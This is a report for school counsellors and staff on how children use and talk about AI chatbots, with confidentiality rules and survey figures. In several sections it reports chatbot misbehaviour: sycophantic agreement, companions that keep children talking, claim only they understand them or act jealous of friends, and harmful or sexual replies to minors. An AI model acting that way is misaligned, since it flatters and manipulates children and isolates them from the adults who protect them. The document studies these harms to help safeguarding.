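# How children and school staff talk about AI, and how school counsellors and psychologists can spot AI-related harm

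## The AI tools children use and the school staff who look after them

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds typed or spoken conversations in ordinary language. Children use chatbots mostly for schoolwork, but many also bring them private matters, such as a quarrel with a friend, a crush, a low mood, or sometimes thoughts of suicide. When these conversations go badly, school staff are often the adults best placed to notice. The student may mention the conversation or show someone a screenshot, or a program on a school laptop may flag what the student typed. Some students also use AI image generators to make fake sexual images of classmates, and the same staff have to deal with those.

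To respond well, staff need some idea of how the tools work. They also need to know what they may keep private and what they must pass on. Privacy rules and job titles differ between countries.

### How a chatbot produces its replies

A modern chatbot uses a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When a student sends a message, the model processes the conversation so far, adds a likely next piece of text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Nobody writes the replies in advance. Older chatbots, which date back to a program called ELIZA in 1966, mostly followed scripts, and users soon reached the end of what the scripts covered.

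Once a model can predict text, developers collect ratings of sample replies and adjust the model to make the kinds of reply people rate highly more likely. This produces much of a chatbot's warm, patient manner, but it is also a source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. In GovTech's *EDSAFE AI Alliance Says AI Companions Necessitate New Policies*, the nonprofit EDSAFE AI Alliance attributes the problem to developers tuning models mainly for user satisfaction. Because agreement pleases people, this tuning makes models more likely to agree even when the user is wrong. If a student types that all her friends secretly despise her, a friend might tell her that this isn't true. A sycophantic chatbot is more likely to sympathise with her version, and since it has never met the friends, it has only her account to go on.

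Other features make a chatbot easy to confide in. Many products store notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so a reply in March can mention the grandmother who was ill in January. The chatbot is available at any hour. It writes "I", uses the student's name and says their feelings make sense, which encourages anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as if it had feelings, intentions or a mind. Confiding in a chatbot on a private phone also usually has no visible consequences. Getting Smart's *What is the Role of School Counselors in the Age of AI?*, an opinion piece by the retired education executive David Ross, cites research in which the practical appeal of such support was its anonymity, availability and immediacy, none of which a school counsellor can fully offer.

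Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues that adolescents learn social skills partly from friction, such as when a friend disagrees or a joke falls flat and the teenager rethinks and tries again. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agreeable removes that friction. The argument is plausible, but it rests on research about teenagers and their peers and on expert consultations, because there are hardly any long-term studies of young chatbot users yet. Neugnot-Cerioli also sees real uses for these tools, such as rehearsing a hard conversation, particularly for teenagers who have no adult they trust.

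### Four kinds of tool

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose chatbot sold as a tool for questions and tasks. An AI companion is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character to talk to. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes companions as digital characters made to form emotional attachments and simulate relationships, for company, entertainment or romance. Its example is Character.AI, where users write their own characters and publish them for others to talk to. Replika is another companion product. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar teenagers from talking to its chatbots, so a student who had a companion there may have moved to another product.

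Schools supply the remaining two kinds themselves. A school wellbeing chatbot is one that a school provides for students' emotional support and that can alert staff. Ross's list of chatbots now used for student support includes Wysa and SchoolAI but also ChatGPT, which shows how loosely people in education use these categories. Monitoring software scans what students type on school devices or accounts and sends alerts to staff; Securly and Gaggle are American examples. Filtering is a separate measure that blocks web pages. Schools in England have to do both, and from September 2026 the government expects them to review how well both work at least once a school year and record the review, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *KCSIE 2026* (2026).

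The distinction between assistant and companion comes from how the products are marketed, and it is a poor guide to how they are used. In one thread with ChatGPT, a student can get help with an essay, ask how to apologise to a friend, and then stay up talking about being lonely. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that a "general chatbot" can become a companion in private. The report therefore looks at how a system behaves in conversation and pays little attention to product type. The EDSAFE coalition found that students also use general chatbots on school-issued devices for personal emotional support.

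OpenAI's own estimate, reported by Getting Smart, also suggests that people can become attached to a product sold as an assistant. The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of emotional reliance on it, which is over a million people out of more than 700 million. OpenAI did not separate teenagers from adults, so a school can't use the figure to estimate how many of its own students are affected. Because reliance is not limited to companion apps, staff will usually learn more by first asking what a student uses the app for, how often and at what hour than by asking which app it is.

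### Who does what in a school

In the United States, a school counsellor supports students' academic, career and emotional needs. The job includes both helping with college applications and comforting students in distress. Under the American School Counselor Association (ASCA) *Ethical Standards for School Counselors*, adopted in 1984 and last revised in 2022, counsellors offer brief counselling, do not diagnose, and help families find outside services when a student needs long-term therapy. In Britain, a school counsellor is usually a therapist with no part in timetables or college applications. In Australia, the person doing similar work may be a school counsellor, a school psychologist or, in Queensland, a guidance officer.

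A school psychologist, called an educational psychologist in Britain, assesses students and advises schools on how to support them. Many divide their week between several schools, and students more typically meet one for a learning difficulty assessment than because of an upsetting experience with a chatbot. A psychologist's training can help when a counsellor is unsure what a student's behaviour means.

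Schools in England also have a designated safeguarding lead, a post with no exact American counterpart. Staff must report any concern about a child's safety to the lead. The lead or a deputy gathers what different staff have noticed, decides whether to involve social workers or the police, and keeps the record.

The school nurse sees students who have headaches, aren't sleeping, or have an injury they don't want to explain. Teachers are the only staff on this list who see students every day, so they are the most likely to notice a change. They don't need to know anything about AI to do this, because the signs that English guidance asks staff to recognise are ordinary ones, such as a marked change in behaviour, withdrawal from friends, or loss of interest in things the student used to enjoy. ASCA's *Ethics FAQs* advises counsellors who are worried about a student to ask teachers to report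 anything out of character. This also avoids sharing the student's full story with the rest of the staff.

### Confidentiality and the duty to report

Confidentiality means that a counsellor keeps private what a student says in counselling. It is more limited with minors than with adults, because parents also have legal rights. ASCA's position statement *The School Counselor and Confidentiality* (1974, revised 2024) says that the counsellor's primary obligation is to the student, but that the counsellor should balance it against the parents' right to guide their child's life. The counsellor must break confidentiality when the law or school policy requires it, or to prevent "serious and foreseeable harm" to the student or someone else. What counts as such harm depends on the child's age and development, the setting, the parents' rights and the nature of the harm, so a counsellor might keep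 a disclosure private for a 17-year-old but not for an 11-year-old.

Counsellors have much less room for judgement when a student's own life may be in danger. Under the ASCA code, they must notify parents "even if the danger appears relatively remote". They consult colleagues such as the nurse or the school psychologist, and they don't play down the danger to parents even if an assessment rates the risk as low, since students may minimise what they feel to avoid a call home. Where possible, the counsellor tells the student first and gives them a say in how the family is told.

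School staff in American states are "mandated reporters", legally required to report suspected abuse or neglect to the authorities. The ASCA code states that counsellors need only reasonable suspicion, not certainty. So if a student's chat history describes being hit at home, the counsellor does not have to establish that it happened before reporting it.

School staff in England report every concern about a child in the same way. They must all read the first part of *Keeping children safe in education*, the Department for Education's statutory guidance, which has been reissued for September 2026. The Department for Education (2026) also drafted a one-page summary that tells staff to take any concern immediately to the safeguarding lead or deputy, and to call 999, the emergency number, if a child is in immediate danger. It adds that data protection law doesn't stop staff from sharing information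 that protects a child. A teacher in Leeds who sees a worrying chat on a student's screen therefore has to pass it on that day, but doesn't have to decide how serious it is. A teacher in Ohio has to know which kind of worry it is, because the law personally requires teachers to report suspected abuse to the authorities, while most other worries go to the counsellor or principal.

A chat log also makes confidentiality harder because it can reveal much besides the worrying part, such as a student's sexuality or months of complaints about a stepfather. Under the ASCA code, counsellors should breach confidence by the least intrusive method and consider when information given to parents would make home unsafe. This suggests telling parents about the danger without handing over the log, although local law or policy may require more. American parents also have a federal right to see their child's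 educational records, and ASCA warns counsellors that this right covers nearly anything they write down about a student, apart from private notes that nobody else sees. A screenshot saved to the student's file is therefore very probably a record that the parents can ask for.

People also disagree about when a chat is worrying. Yu and colleagues showed excerpts from real Character.AI conversations, donated by 11 young people aged 13 to 21, to parents and to experts with a background in developmental psychology. Parents tended to treat a single event, such as one mention of suicide or one flirtatious line, as high risk, while the experts looked for repetition and duration. The study was small, with eight parents and 13 experts in the main round, all recruited online in the United States. Under school rules, one mention of suicide is enough to act on, which matches the parents' approach. For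 flirtation or dependence, the experts' approach seems better, and staff can only learn the pattern by asking the student about it.

These duties all fall on people, so a child who tells a teacher about abuse sets a legal process going, while the same words typed to a chatbot at home trigger only whatever response the company has built. The EDSAFE coalition wants companies to build more. Ji Soo Song, who contributed to its report, told GovTech that vendors should develop features that can detect a student's thoughts of self-harm and report them to the necessary authorities. School counsellors are wary of receiving such reports. Under the ASCA code, they should argue against any alert tool that staff must watch constantly. ASCA prefers alerts to go straight to parents, partly because a school that receives one may be liable for what happens next.

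### How much time a counsellor has

Since 1965 ASCA has recommended a ratio of 250 students per counsellor. The latest national figure, which ASCA (2026) published in February, is 371 for the 2024–25 school year, down from 376 the year before and the lowest since the association began counting in 1986. The accompanying table, *Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio 2024–2025*, gives 372, which matches its totals. State ratios range from 172 in Vermont to 570 in Arizona.

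Elementary and middle schools have more students per counsellor than the average, and high schools have fewer. Using the 35 states that report the two groups separately, ASCA estimates 571 to 694 students per counsellor in elementary and middle schools and 195 to 224 in high schools, which meets the recommendation. Many chatbots first permit independent use at 13, when a typical American child is still in middle school. Children can therefore get their own accounts while they are still in the schools with the most students per counsellor.

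In ASCA's *State of the Profession 2025* (2026), a survey conducted in October 2025, school counsellors reported spending 27% of their time on counselling, 17% on teaching lessons and 13% on tasks that aren't part of the job, such as coordinating tests and covering absent teachers' classes. About one in ten of those invited replied, and nearly nine in ten of the 6,238 who did were ASCA members, so the survey may well overrepresent counsellors in schools that take the role seriously.

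Taken at face value, 27% of a 40-hour week is just under 11 hours of counselling, or less than two minutes for each of 372 students. A counsellor who instead gave half an hour a week to each student in difficulty could see about 21 of them, or 6% of the caseload, with no time left for a crisis. With a caseload of the recommended 250, those 21 students would still be only about 8%. Yet 81% of the respondents sit on their school's crisis team, where the duty they mentioned most often was suicide risk assessment, a structured interview to judge how much danger a person is in.

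A counsellor can't go looking for students whose chatbot use has become harmful, and will mostly learn about them from a teacher who noticed a change, a worried friend, a parent or an alert.

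## How children talk about AI

Worries about a student's chatbot use often start with something the student said, but adults can easily read too much into such remarks or miss them. A twelve-year-old who says "Chat said it's fine" may only mean that she looked something up. A fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot every night may never call it a friend. Since 2023, researchers have recorded a fair amount of what children say about chatbots, mostly in small studies, and a few have tested whether children's choice of words is linked to a belief that the chatbot thinks or feels.

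### "Chat", "they" and "she"

Students often shorten ChatGPT to "Chat". In Torch's *Stop letting AI write your life* (2026), a columnist for an American high-school newspaper recalls praising a classmate's script and asking how she had written it so fast. The classmate lowered her voice and said, "Just use 'Chat.'" The columnist hears the phrase all over the school and worries that the nickname builds trust and dependence. It might, but the columnist doesn't test the idea, and teenagers shorten the names of most things they use daily.

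In AIEOU's *What do secondary students think about AI?*, the teacher and researcher Alex More writes that some students use "chat" as a verb to mean using programs such as ChatGPT. More interviewed groups of students aged 11 to 14 and noticed that they called AI "they" and "them" rather than "it", which More takes as a hint that they see it as some kind of being. The pronoun is ambiguous evidence, since English speakers also use "they" for a company or for several programs at once. The same students thought a robot teacher was a silly idea. One asked how an AI would know to be kind on a morning when the student's dog had died, and said a human teacher "would understand and be nice to me".

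Older students do something similar. *The verbification of ChatGPT*, in The Stanford Daily, quotes the writer's university classmate, who relayed ChatGPT's homework advice using "she said". Nothing suggests that the classmate thought ChatGPT was a woman.

Adults can also misunderstand the word "chat". *The Slang Evolution* (Gordoni) explains that livestreamers call their viewers "chat", after the window where viewers type comments, and that children have started using it as an ironic nickname for their friends. *Bespoke Gibberish or Necessary Strategies* (Gold, 2025), a brief for teachers, highlights the same usage as slang worth their attention. So a child who calls out "Chat, did you catch that?" is talking to the other children in the room, and a teacher who overhears "I told chat" needs to ask whether the child means friends or an AI chatbot.

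### The unease about cheating

When children talk about AI in school, they often discuss whether using it is fair. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research surveyed 147 pupils in four schools, most of them about 11 or 12 years old. RNZ's *Dire need for AI support in primary, intermediate schools survey shows* (2025) reports that, depending on the school, 55% to 72% of pupils agreed that using AI "sometimes feels like cheating". The share who agreed that too much of it can make it hard for children to learn on their own ranged from 38% to 74% across the schools.

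Older students in the United States give similar answers. Mary Catherine Reljac, who runs the Fox Chapel Area School District near Pittsburgh, interviewed middle- and high-school students about AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In Digital Promise's *Hearing from Students* (2026), one high-school student calls AI "kind of the easy way out in most ways". Another remembers it claiming that Columbus made four trillion voyages to America and back, and says it sounds confident even when it's wrong. A middle-school student describes pasting in a maths problem and getting paragraphs of explanation. By 2026 the students were naming products that few adults would list, such as Goth AI. They may have been more sober about AI with the head of their own district than they are among friends, and the account doesn't give the number of students interviewed.

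Part of the unease comes from unclear rules. UChicago Computer Science describes interviews with 18 high-school students who had to work out what counted as legitimate AI use in each classroom because their schools gave almost no general guidance. Students who are unsure of the rules may well keep quiet about all their AI use, including conversations unrelated to homework. No study here tests that, but it is a reason for counsellors to say early on that they aren't asking about cheating.

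### Whether children think the machine is alive

Children's ideas about AI vary widely. Oxford University Press, which keeps a database of children's writing, reports in *'Kindness' chosen as Children's Word of the Year 2024* that stories about AI often use the phrase "take over the world" but also feature machines that feel for humans. In *Chatbots, fake friends and relationships education* (2026), the PSHE Association, a British body that supports teachers of personal, social and health education, says that almost a third of young chatbot users believe the machines can "feel" things and be their friend. The association names no survey as the source, and the figure combines two beliefs, but a child can call something a friend without thinking that it feels.

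*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, July 2026) is a systematic review and the fullest survey of the research. Jayathilake and Ma searched three databases for studies, published between 2022 and August 2025, in which people under 18 used a chatbot built on a language model. They read 178 papers in full and included 35. Of these, 18 came from the United States and 28 used OpenAI's models. The most studied age was twelve.

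The review first asks what leads children to treat a chatbot as a person. It builds on a psychological theory from 2007 with three parts: people explain an unfamiliar thing by what they know best, which is other people; they want to predict what it will do; and they want company. Jayathilake and Ma found four features of chatbots that encourage the habit:

- In 19 studies the chatbot had a human-like persona, with a backstory, a voice or simply the word "I".
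- In 16 it acted as a supportive companion, for instance by introducing itself as "your AI friend".
- In 14 it adjusted its help to the child as a patient tutor would.
- In 10 it was a fantasy character, such as a penguin, an emu or a friendly tree.

The review concludes from studies of fantasy characters that conversation alone is enough to make children see a mind, so giving a chatbot a robot's face would do little to protect them. That may be right, but many of those characters also had cartoon faces, voices or moving bodies, so the studies don't isolate the effect of conversation.

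The review then groups children's behaviour into types. In 20 studies they formed a social relationship with the chatbot, treating it as a teacher, a playmate, a close friend or a kind of parent. In 12 they explained breakdowns in human terms, saying that a silent chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or dead. In another 12 they showed a mixture of respect and disrespect. Children said "please" and "thank you", some felt "like an idiot" beside the chatbot, and some teenagers insulted it on purpose. In 10 studies children tested what was safe to say to the chatbot, by asking its age and favourite things or by telling it secrets and family conflicts. The teenagers in these studies valued the chatbot as a listener that wouldn't judge them.

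Jayathilake and Ma call the remaining outcome, found in 8 studies, "dual consciousness". A child correctly says that humans programmed the chatbot, then asks it what its favourite colour is or whether it is happy. The two researchers interpret this as a willing suspension of disbelief, much like talking to a puppet. On that reading, a child who says "he gets me" about a chatbot is not necessarily confused about what it is, and correcting the pronoun will not achieve much.

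The review also claims that outcomes change with age, with romance and deliberate abuse appearing only in adolescence, but both of those findings come from a single study. The review counted studies that spanned several developmental stages under each stage, which blurs any pattern by age. A more general weakness is that most of the 35 studies consisted of one session or a few short ones. They record how children talk to a chatbot that is new to them, usually with a researcher close by, whereas a student who sees a counsellor may have been talking to one for a year.

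### Five-year-olds on a red panda

Researchers can check whether children mean what they say about a chatbot by asking them the same questions about a person. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* with 23 American children aged five and six. Each child made up stories in three sessions of up to ten minutes, one with a chatbot, one with a parent and one with both. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and appeared on screen as Fluffo, an animated red panda who lived in the nearby mountains. Afterwards the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do. There were five questions on each area of ability, so scores for each area run from 0 to 5.

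| What the children credited | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving (such as seeing and hearing) | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling (such as happiness and sadness) | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining (such as pretending and joking) | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing (such as understanding and learning) | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The children rated their parents higher than Fluffo in every area, so they did not take it for a person, but they still credited it with considerable mental abilities. Its highest scores, for perceiving and knowing, are the least worrying, because Fluffo did register what the children said and built stories from it. The score for feeling is more worrying, but some children may have been answering about a fictional character, since the researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character with a home and it had chatted with the families about favourite foods. Only two of the 23 children had used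 an AI chatbot before.

Kim and colleagues found no link between how much mind children saw in Fluffo and how they behaved. Children who saw more mind in it didn't take more turns in the conversation and weren't more likely to name Fluffo as their favourite partner. With so few children, the study could only have detected fairly large effects, so it doesn't rule out a weaker link. Of the 19 children who picked a favourite session, eight chose Fluffo alone, seven chose Fluffo with a parent, and four chose the parent alone. Yet children exchanged turns more than four times as often with a parent as with Fluffo.

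The researchers also measured blood flow at the front of the children's brains. Children who thought Fluffo could see and hear showed more activity in a region people use to work out what others are thinking, but only when alone with the chatbot. With a parent there, the pattern reversed. The researchers suggest the parent may have helped the children make sense of Fluffo, but the session with both parent and chatbot always came last, so the children's familiarity with Fluffo could also explain the change.

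### What the chatbot's own wording does

There is better evidence on the human-like words chatbots use for themselves than on the human-like words children use for chatbots, which adults tend to worry about. In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, read two short chats in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas in a group project. One chatbot wrote warmly in the first person, telling the student that it cared and was "always here to listen". The other was kind but spoke in general terms and pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings. Both encouraged the student to raise the matter with the group.

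More of the young people preferred the warm chatbot than the plain one, while parents were more likely than their children to prefer the plain one. On scales from 1 to 5, the young people rated the warm chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30), more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83). The paper describes the two as similarly helpful, although the raw averages for helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88) differ more than those for trust.

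So a few lines of affectionate text are enough to make a chatbot seem more like a person and easier to feel close to. But the student talking to the warm chatbot also opens by calling the day "awful", while the other student says it "wasn't good", and some of the extra closeness may come from that stronger feeling. More importantly, the participants read someone else's conversation once rather than confiding in a chatbot themselves, and nobody followed up to see whether closeness turned into dependence.

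The young people who preferred the warm chatbot reported worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plain one or liked both. This finding comes closest to showing harm, but it is better evidence of who prefers warm language than of how that language affects them. Lonely or anxious children may want a warmer reply, as they might from a person.

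These studies suggest that the way a child talks is a poor warning sign. Children who know that a program has no feelings still say "she" and "thank you", and the five- and six-year-olds who believed a program had a mind didn't talk more than the others. What the chatbot says about itself probably deserves more attention. If a student mentions that it promised always to be there, or said it cared about her, staff learn what kind of replies the product is giving her. But whether those replies are harming her depends on what has happened to her sleep, friendships and mood.

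### Tool, confidant, partner

It helps to listen for whether a student talks about a chatbot as a tool, a confidant or a partner. Students who treat it as a tool say things like "just use Chat" or talk about pasting in the maths. Those who treat it as a confidant talk about telling it things, venting to it or asking it for advice about people. Those who treat it as a partner use the vocabulary of dating and love, and often call it by a character's name instead of the product's. The same student can talk in all three ways.

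Children who say they talk to AI "like a friend" could mean anything from joking with a chatbot to confiding in it every night. In the New Zealand survey, the share of AI users who said this ranged from 12% at one school to 47% at a girls' school, though the 47% may represent only a dozen or so pupils.

A much larger body of talk comes from Reddit, a discussion site made up of separate communities. Teenagers' own accounts are useful because research on young people and AI mostly takes its idea of safety from adults, according to an earlier review cited in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026). *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared posts from two communities for teenagers and six for parents, dating from January 2023 to July 2026. The researchers used a language model to pick out posts about young people's use of AI for company, comfort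 or role-play, which left 1,489 from the teenagers' communities and 139 from the parents'. They checked the model's theme labels against their own on 100 posts, then used it to label every post. The shares below are of posts, so they don't show how many teenagers do any of these things.

| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or personal advice | 31% | 19% |
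| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Calling AI a friend or companion | 4% | 9% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

The teenagers' posts describe getting support or advice from AI about eight times as often as they describe AI as a friend. An adult who listens only for the word "friend" will therefore miss most of the students who confide in a chatbot. These students are more likely to say that they talked something through with it or had nobody else to tell. A few of the teenagers called it a replacement for a therapist.

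### What parents do not see

Berkane and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to what people outside the conversation can notice. Parents can notice long hours and late nights, so they raise dependence almost as often as teenagers do. Explicit messages stand out when a parent reads the chat, which would explain why sexual content dominates the parents' posts. A chat about a row with a friend is harder to notice because it looks like any other conversation. This would explain why parents write about such use less often than teenagers do and seldom count comfort among the benefits.

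Parents and teenagers notice different parts of the same problems. Parents write about sexual messages and hardly ever about romance, whereas teenagers also describe dating a character or falling in love with one. Parents fear that the chatbot is replacing their child's talks with them, while teenagers describe it also taking the place of friends and of boyfriends or girlfriends. Some teenagers raise concerns that parents don't mention, such as chatbots that promote an ideal body shape, or the lack of guaranteed confidentiality when a chat is used as therapy. Many parents also can't say what the product is. Teenagers named a companion app in 49% of their posts and parents in 24%, and some parents were unsure whether their child was talking to a program or a person.

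The explanation is persuasive, but others also fit. People post in parenting communities when something has alarmed them, and a parent who knows that a daughter asks ChatGPT about her friendships may see no reason to write about it. We therefore can't tell from the posts whether parents don't know about this use or don't mind it. There are also few posts from parents, and a noticeable share concern young children rather than teenagers. Anyone can post in a community for teenagers, including adults. The label for emotional support as a benefit was one of the less reliable ones, although labelling errors alone can't explain a gap as wide as 27% to 5%.

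Parents respond to what they notice. They describe limiting or blocking access in 39% of posts, checking on the child in 37% (mostly by reading chat logs), talking with the child in 32%, and using the chatbot together in only 3%. Reading logs is a poor way to spot a child who uses a chatbot as a confidant, because often no single message stands out. School staff are not part of these conversations either, so they are likely to learn about this kind of use only if the student chooses to describe it.

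### Slang and half-told things

Adults can misunderstand children's slang even when they see it. Manisha Mehta was still at middle school in California when she wrote a study of her generation's slang with a computer scientist. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional content moderators and four AI models on 100 expressions from games, social media and videos. The questions covered what the expressions mean, how context changes them and when they signal harm. The study found a gap in understanding between the children and both the adults and the models.

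Most of the difficulty comes from context. "Let him cook" can be sincere encouragement for a skilled player or mockery of one who is about to lose. "You ate that up" is high praise under a drawing, but under a selfie, with a skull emoji, it can be ridicule. In the study's example, a second user joins in and the poster deletes the selfie.

"Are you fr" ("for real") can be a plain question or a jab the speaker can deny. 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'* adds "secure the bag" and "sigma" to the phrases the models failed to recognise. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones very likely recognise all of these phrases. But slang keeps changing, and whether a phrase is a sneer still depends on who says it to whom.

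Oxford University Press' *Peace named Oxford Children's Word of the Year for 2025* (2026) reports that 72% of almost 5,000 British children aged 6 to 14 thought it important to have words that they use only with friends. A glossary for staff will therefore always lag behind children's slang, and asking the student what a phrase meant, and who said it, is quicker and more reliable. Mehta and Giunchiglia add that children often avoid asking for help because they expect adults not to understand their online world, so an adult who asks without pretending to know the slang may gain some trust.

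Children's most serious remarks may contain no slang. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) draws on decades of child-protection research showing that children who are being hurt rarely say so directly. They mention it in passing, say it happened to a friend, ask whether something is normal, or say it and take it back. In August 2026, Egal and Taskin wrote five messages like these and sent each to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In one, a child asking for homework help also mentions that something happened at home.

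None of the 30 replies asked the open, non-leading question that trained interviewers use when a child has told part of a story. All six chatbots recognised the danger when the child described the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret, but none did when the child mentioned their own trouble in passing. When the child described violence and then took it back, three still treated it as a concern and three accepted that it was nothing. The test was small, and the researchers invented the messages and scored the replies themselves. But the messages the chatbots missed resemble what a teacher hears at the end of a lesson, when the teacher can ask the child to say more.

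## How many children take personal matters to AI

Published estimates of how many AI users turn to it for emotional support range from 3% to 70%. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) cites a review that attributes this range to inconsistent definitions. A head teacher could use the estimates to argue that most students confide in a chatbot or that hardly any do. Before relying on an estimate, it helps to know who was surveyed, how they understood the question, and whether the percentage refers to all children or only to those who use AI.

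### An Australian survey of 1,950 children

The most detailed recent figures on under-18s come from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 online between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They recruited through a commercial panel of people who had agreed to receive survey invitations. A parent on the panel gave consent, and one child from the family then took the survey, which lasted 5 to 13 minutes. Quotas kept the sample close to the Australian population on age, gender, region, neighbourhood advantage, Indigenous identity and home language, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct the small remaining differences.

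Quotas can't correct for all the ways that families who join survey panels differ from other families. Panel families may be more comfortable online than most, which would push the figures up. A child who gets the questionnaire through a parent may leave out an app the parent doesn't know about, which would push the figures down. Such omissions are probably more of a problem for AI companions than for AI assistants. Among parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose child had used a companion.

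The researchers showed children a list of named products and let them add others. The researchers then sorted the products into assistants and companions based on how the makers market them, so no child had to decide what "companion" means. The study left out image generators and other single-task tools, as well as home assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

By this method, 78% of the children had used an AI assistant at some time and 8% an AI companion. ChatGPT alone accounted for 70%. In the four weeks before the survey, 65% had used an assistant and 4% a companion.

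Most of the other results are percentages of the 1,539 children who had ever used either kind of tool, about 79% of the sample. Multiplying by 0.79 converts them to shares of all children, so the 20% of users who had asked for advice about their mental health or wellbeing are about 16% of the whole sample.

| What the child had ever done or experienced | Users | All children |
|---|---|---|
| Any personal or social use | 54% | 43% |
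| Asked what to do in a situation | 33% | 26% |
| Talked about feelings or challenges | 22% | 17% |
| Asked for advice about mental health or wellbeing | 20% | 16% |
| Hung out or chatted, a bit like with a friend | 17% | 13% |
| Told it something they had told nobody else | 12% | 9% |
| Had a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction | 20% | 16% |
| Flirted, been romantic or dated (ages 13 to 17 only) | 7% | 6% |

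The 54% in the top row includes the third of users who had asked about their physical health, and an earlier generation would probably have typed many of those questions into a search engine. When the researchers asked why children had used AI, 29% of users gave a reason to do with personal support or connection, and only 6% said they had needed someone to talk to. All these figures cover any past use, however rare, so a child who once asked how to calm down before a swimming race counts the same as one who confides in a chatbot every night.

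Half of the children who had used assistants had done so for a personal or social purpose, as had 45% of companion users. Assistant users more often sought personal advice (46% against 28%), while companion users more often chatted for company, role-played or flirted (43% against 28%). Similar shares had talked about their feelings, 20% with assistants and 23% with companions. The companion figures come from only 77 children, so small differences mean little.

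Children who discussed personal things with ChatGPT had usually used it before. Of these children, 9% said they did so the first time they used it, 34% after using it a few times and 35% after using it a lot. A student who at first uses ChatGPT only for schoolwork may later talk to it about personal matters.

### What the 20% for harm includes

One in five users had encountered something that the researchers class as potentially inappropriate or harmful, which is a broad category. The most common type was controlling behaviour, reported by 13% of users. This included chatbots that tried to keep the child talking (8%), suggested that only they really understood the child (5%), or claimed to be jealous of time the child spent with friends or family (3%). Many chatbots end their replies with another question, and some children may have reported this as trying to keep them talking. A chatbot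 telling a child that nobody else understands them is much more serious.

A further 9% of users had seen hateful or unfair remarks about a group of people, and 6% had received harmful advice. The 6% includes the 4% of users who said a chatbot had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. In a school of 1,000 students with the same pattern, that would be about 30 children. Seven per cent of teenage users had received nude or sexual images or had sexual chats, though the researchers didn't ask whether the teenagers had requested them.

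About one in three American teenagers who use AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, according to a survey summarised by CHC, a children's mental health organisation in California. Discomfort is a looser test than harm, and the figure covers only companion users, not all users of AI.

Almost half of the Australian users (47%) had felt something negative while using AI, most often confusion. Of those, 27% had never told a real person how they felt. Teenagers were less likely than children aged 10 to 12 to have told someone at least some of the time (59% compared with 73%). The survey closed five days before new Australian rules on age-restricted material in AI services took effect, so its results describe the period before those rules.

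### Why other surveys give other numbers

In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion (Education Week, 2025). The Pew Research Center found that 12% of American teenagers turn to AI for emotional support, according to Silberling (2026) in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. In Ontario, 21% of young people had sought emotional help from AI, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. But Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, put the share of adolescents in England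 at 2.7%.

| Source | Who answered | When | What counted | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education Week, on Common Sense Media | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | April to May 2025 | Having used an "AI companion" | 72% |
| University of Ottawa | 39,761 Ontario students, grades 4 to 12 | May 2025 to March 2026 | Turning to AI for help with feelings or relationships | 21% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Ever asking for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
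| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 | February to March 2026 | Ever asking for advice about mental health or wellbeing | 16% |
| Silberling, on Pew | American teenagers | Published February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 English students, mostly 11 to 18 | February to May 2025 | Using AI as a source of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |

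The 72% differs from the other figures because it measures something else. Robb, one of the survey's authors, acknowledged in Education Week that confusion over the term may have inflated the number a little, though he thought many teenagers were still using companions. A teenager who chats with ChatGPT could reasonably have said yes. When Australian children ticked named products, the figure for ages 13 to 17 was 10%, and I doubt that American teenagers are seven times as likely to use companions as Australian ones.

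In answer to follow-up questions, just over one in ten companion users said they had turned to an AI companion for mental health advice or emotional support, which is 7% or 8% of all the teenagers surveyed.

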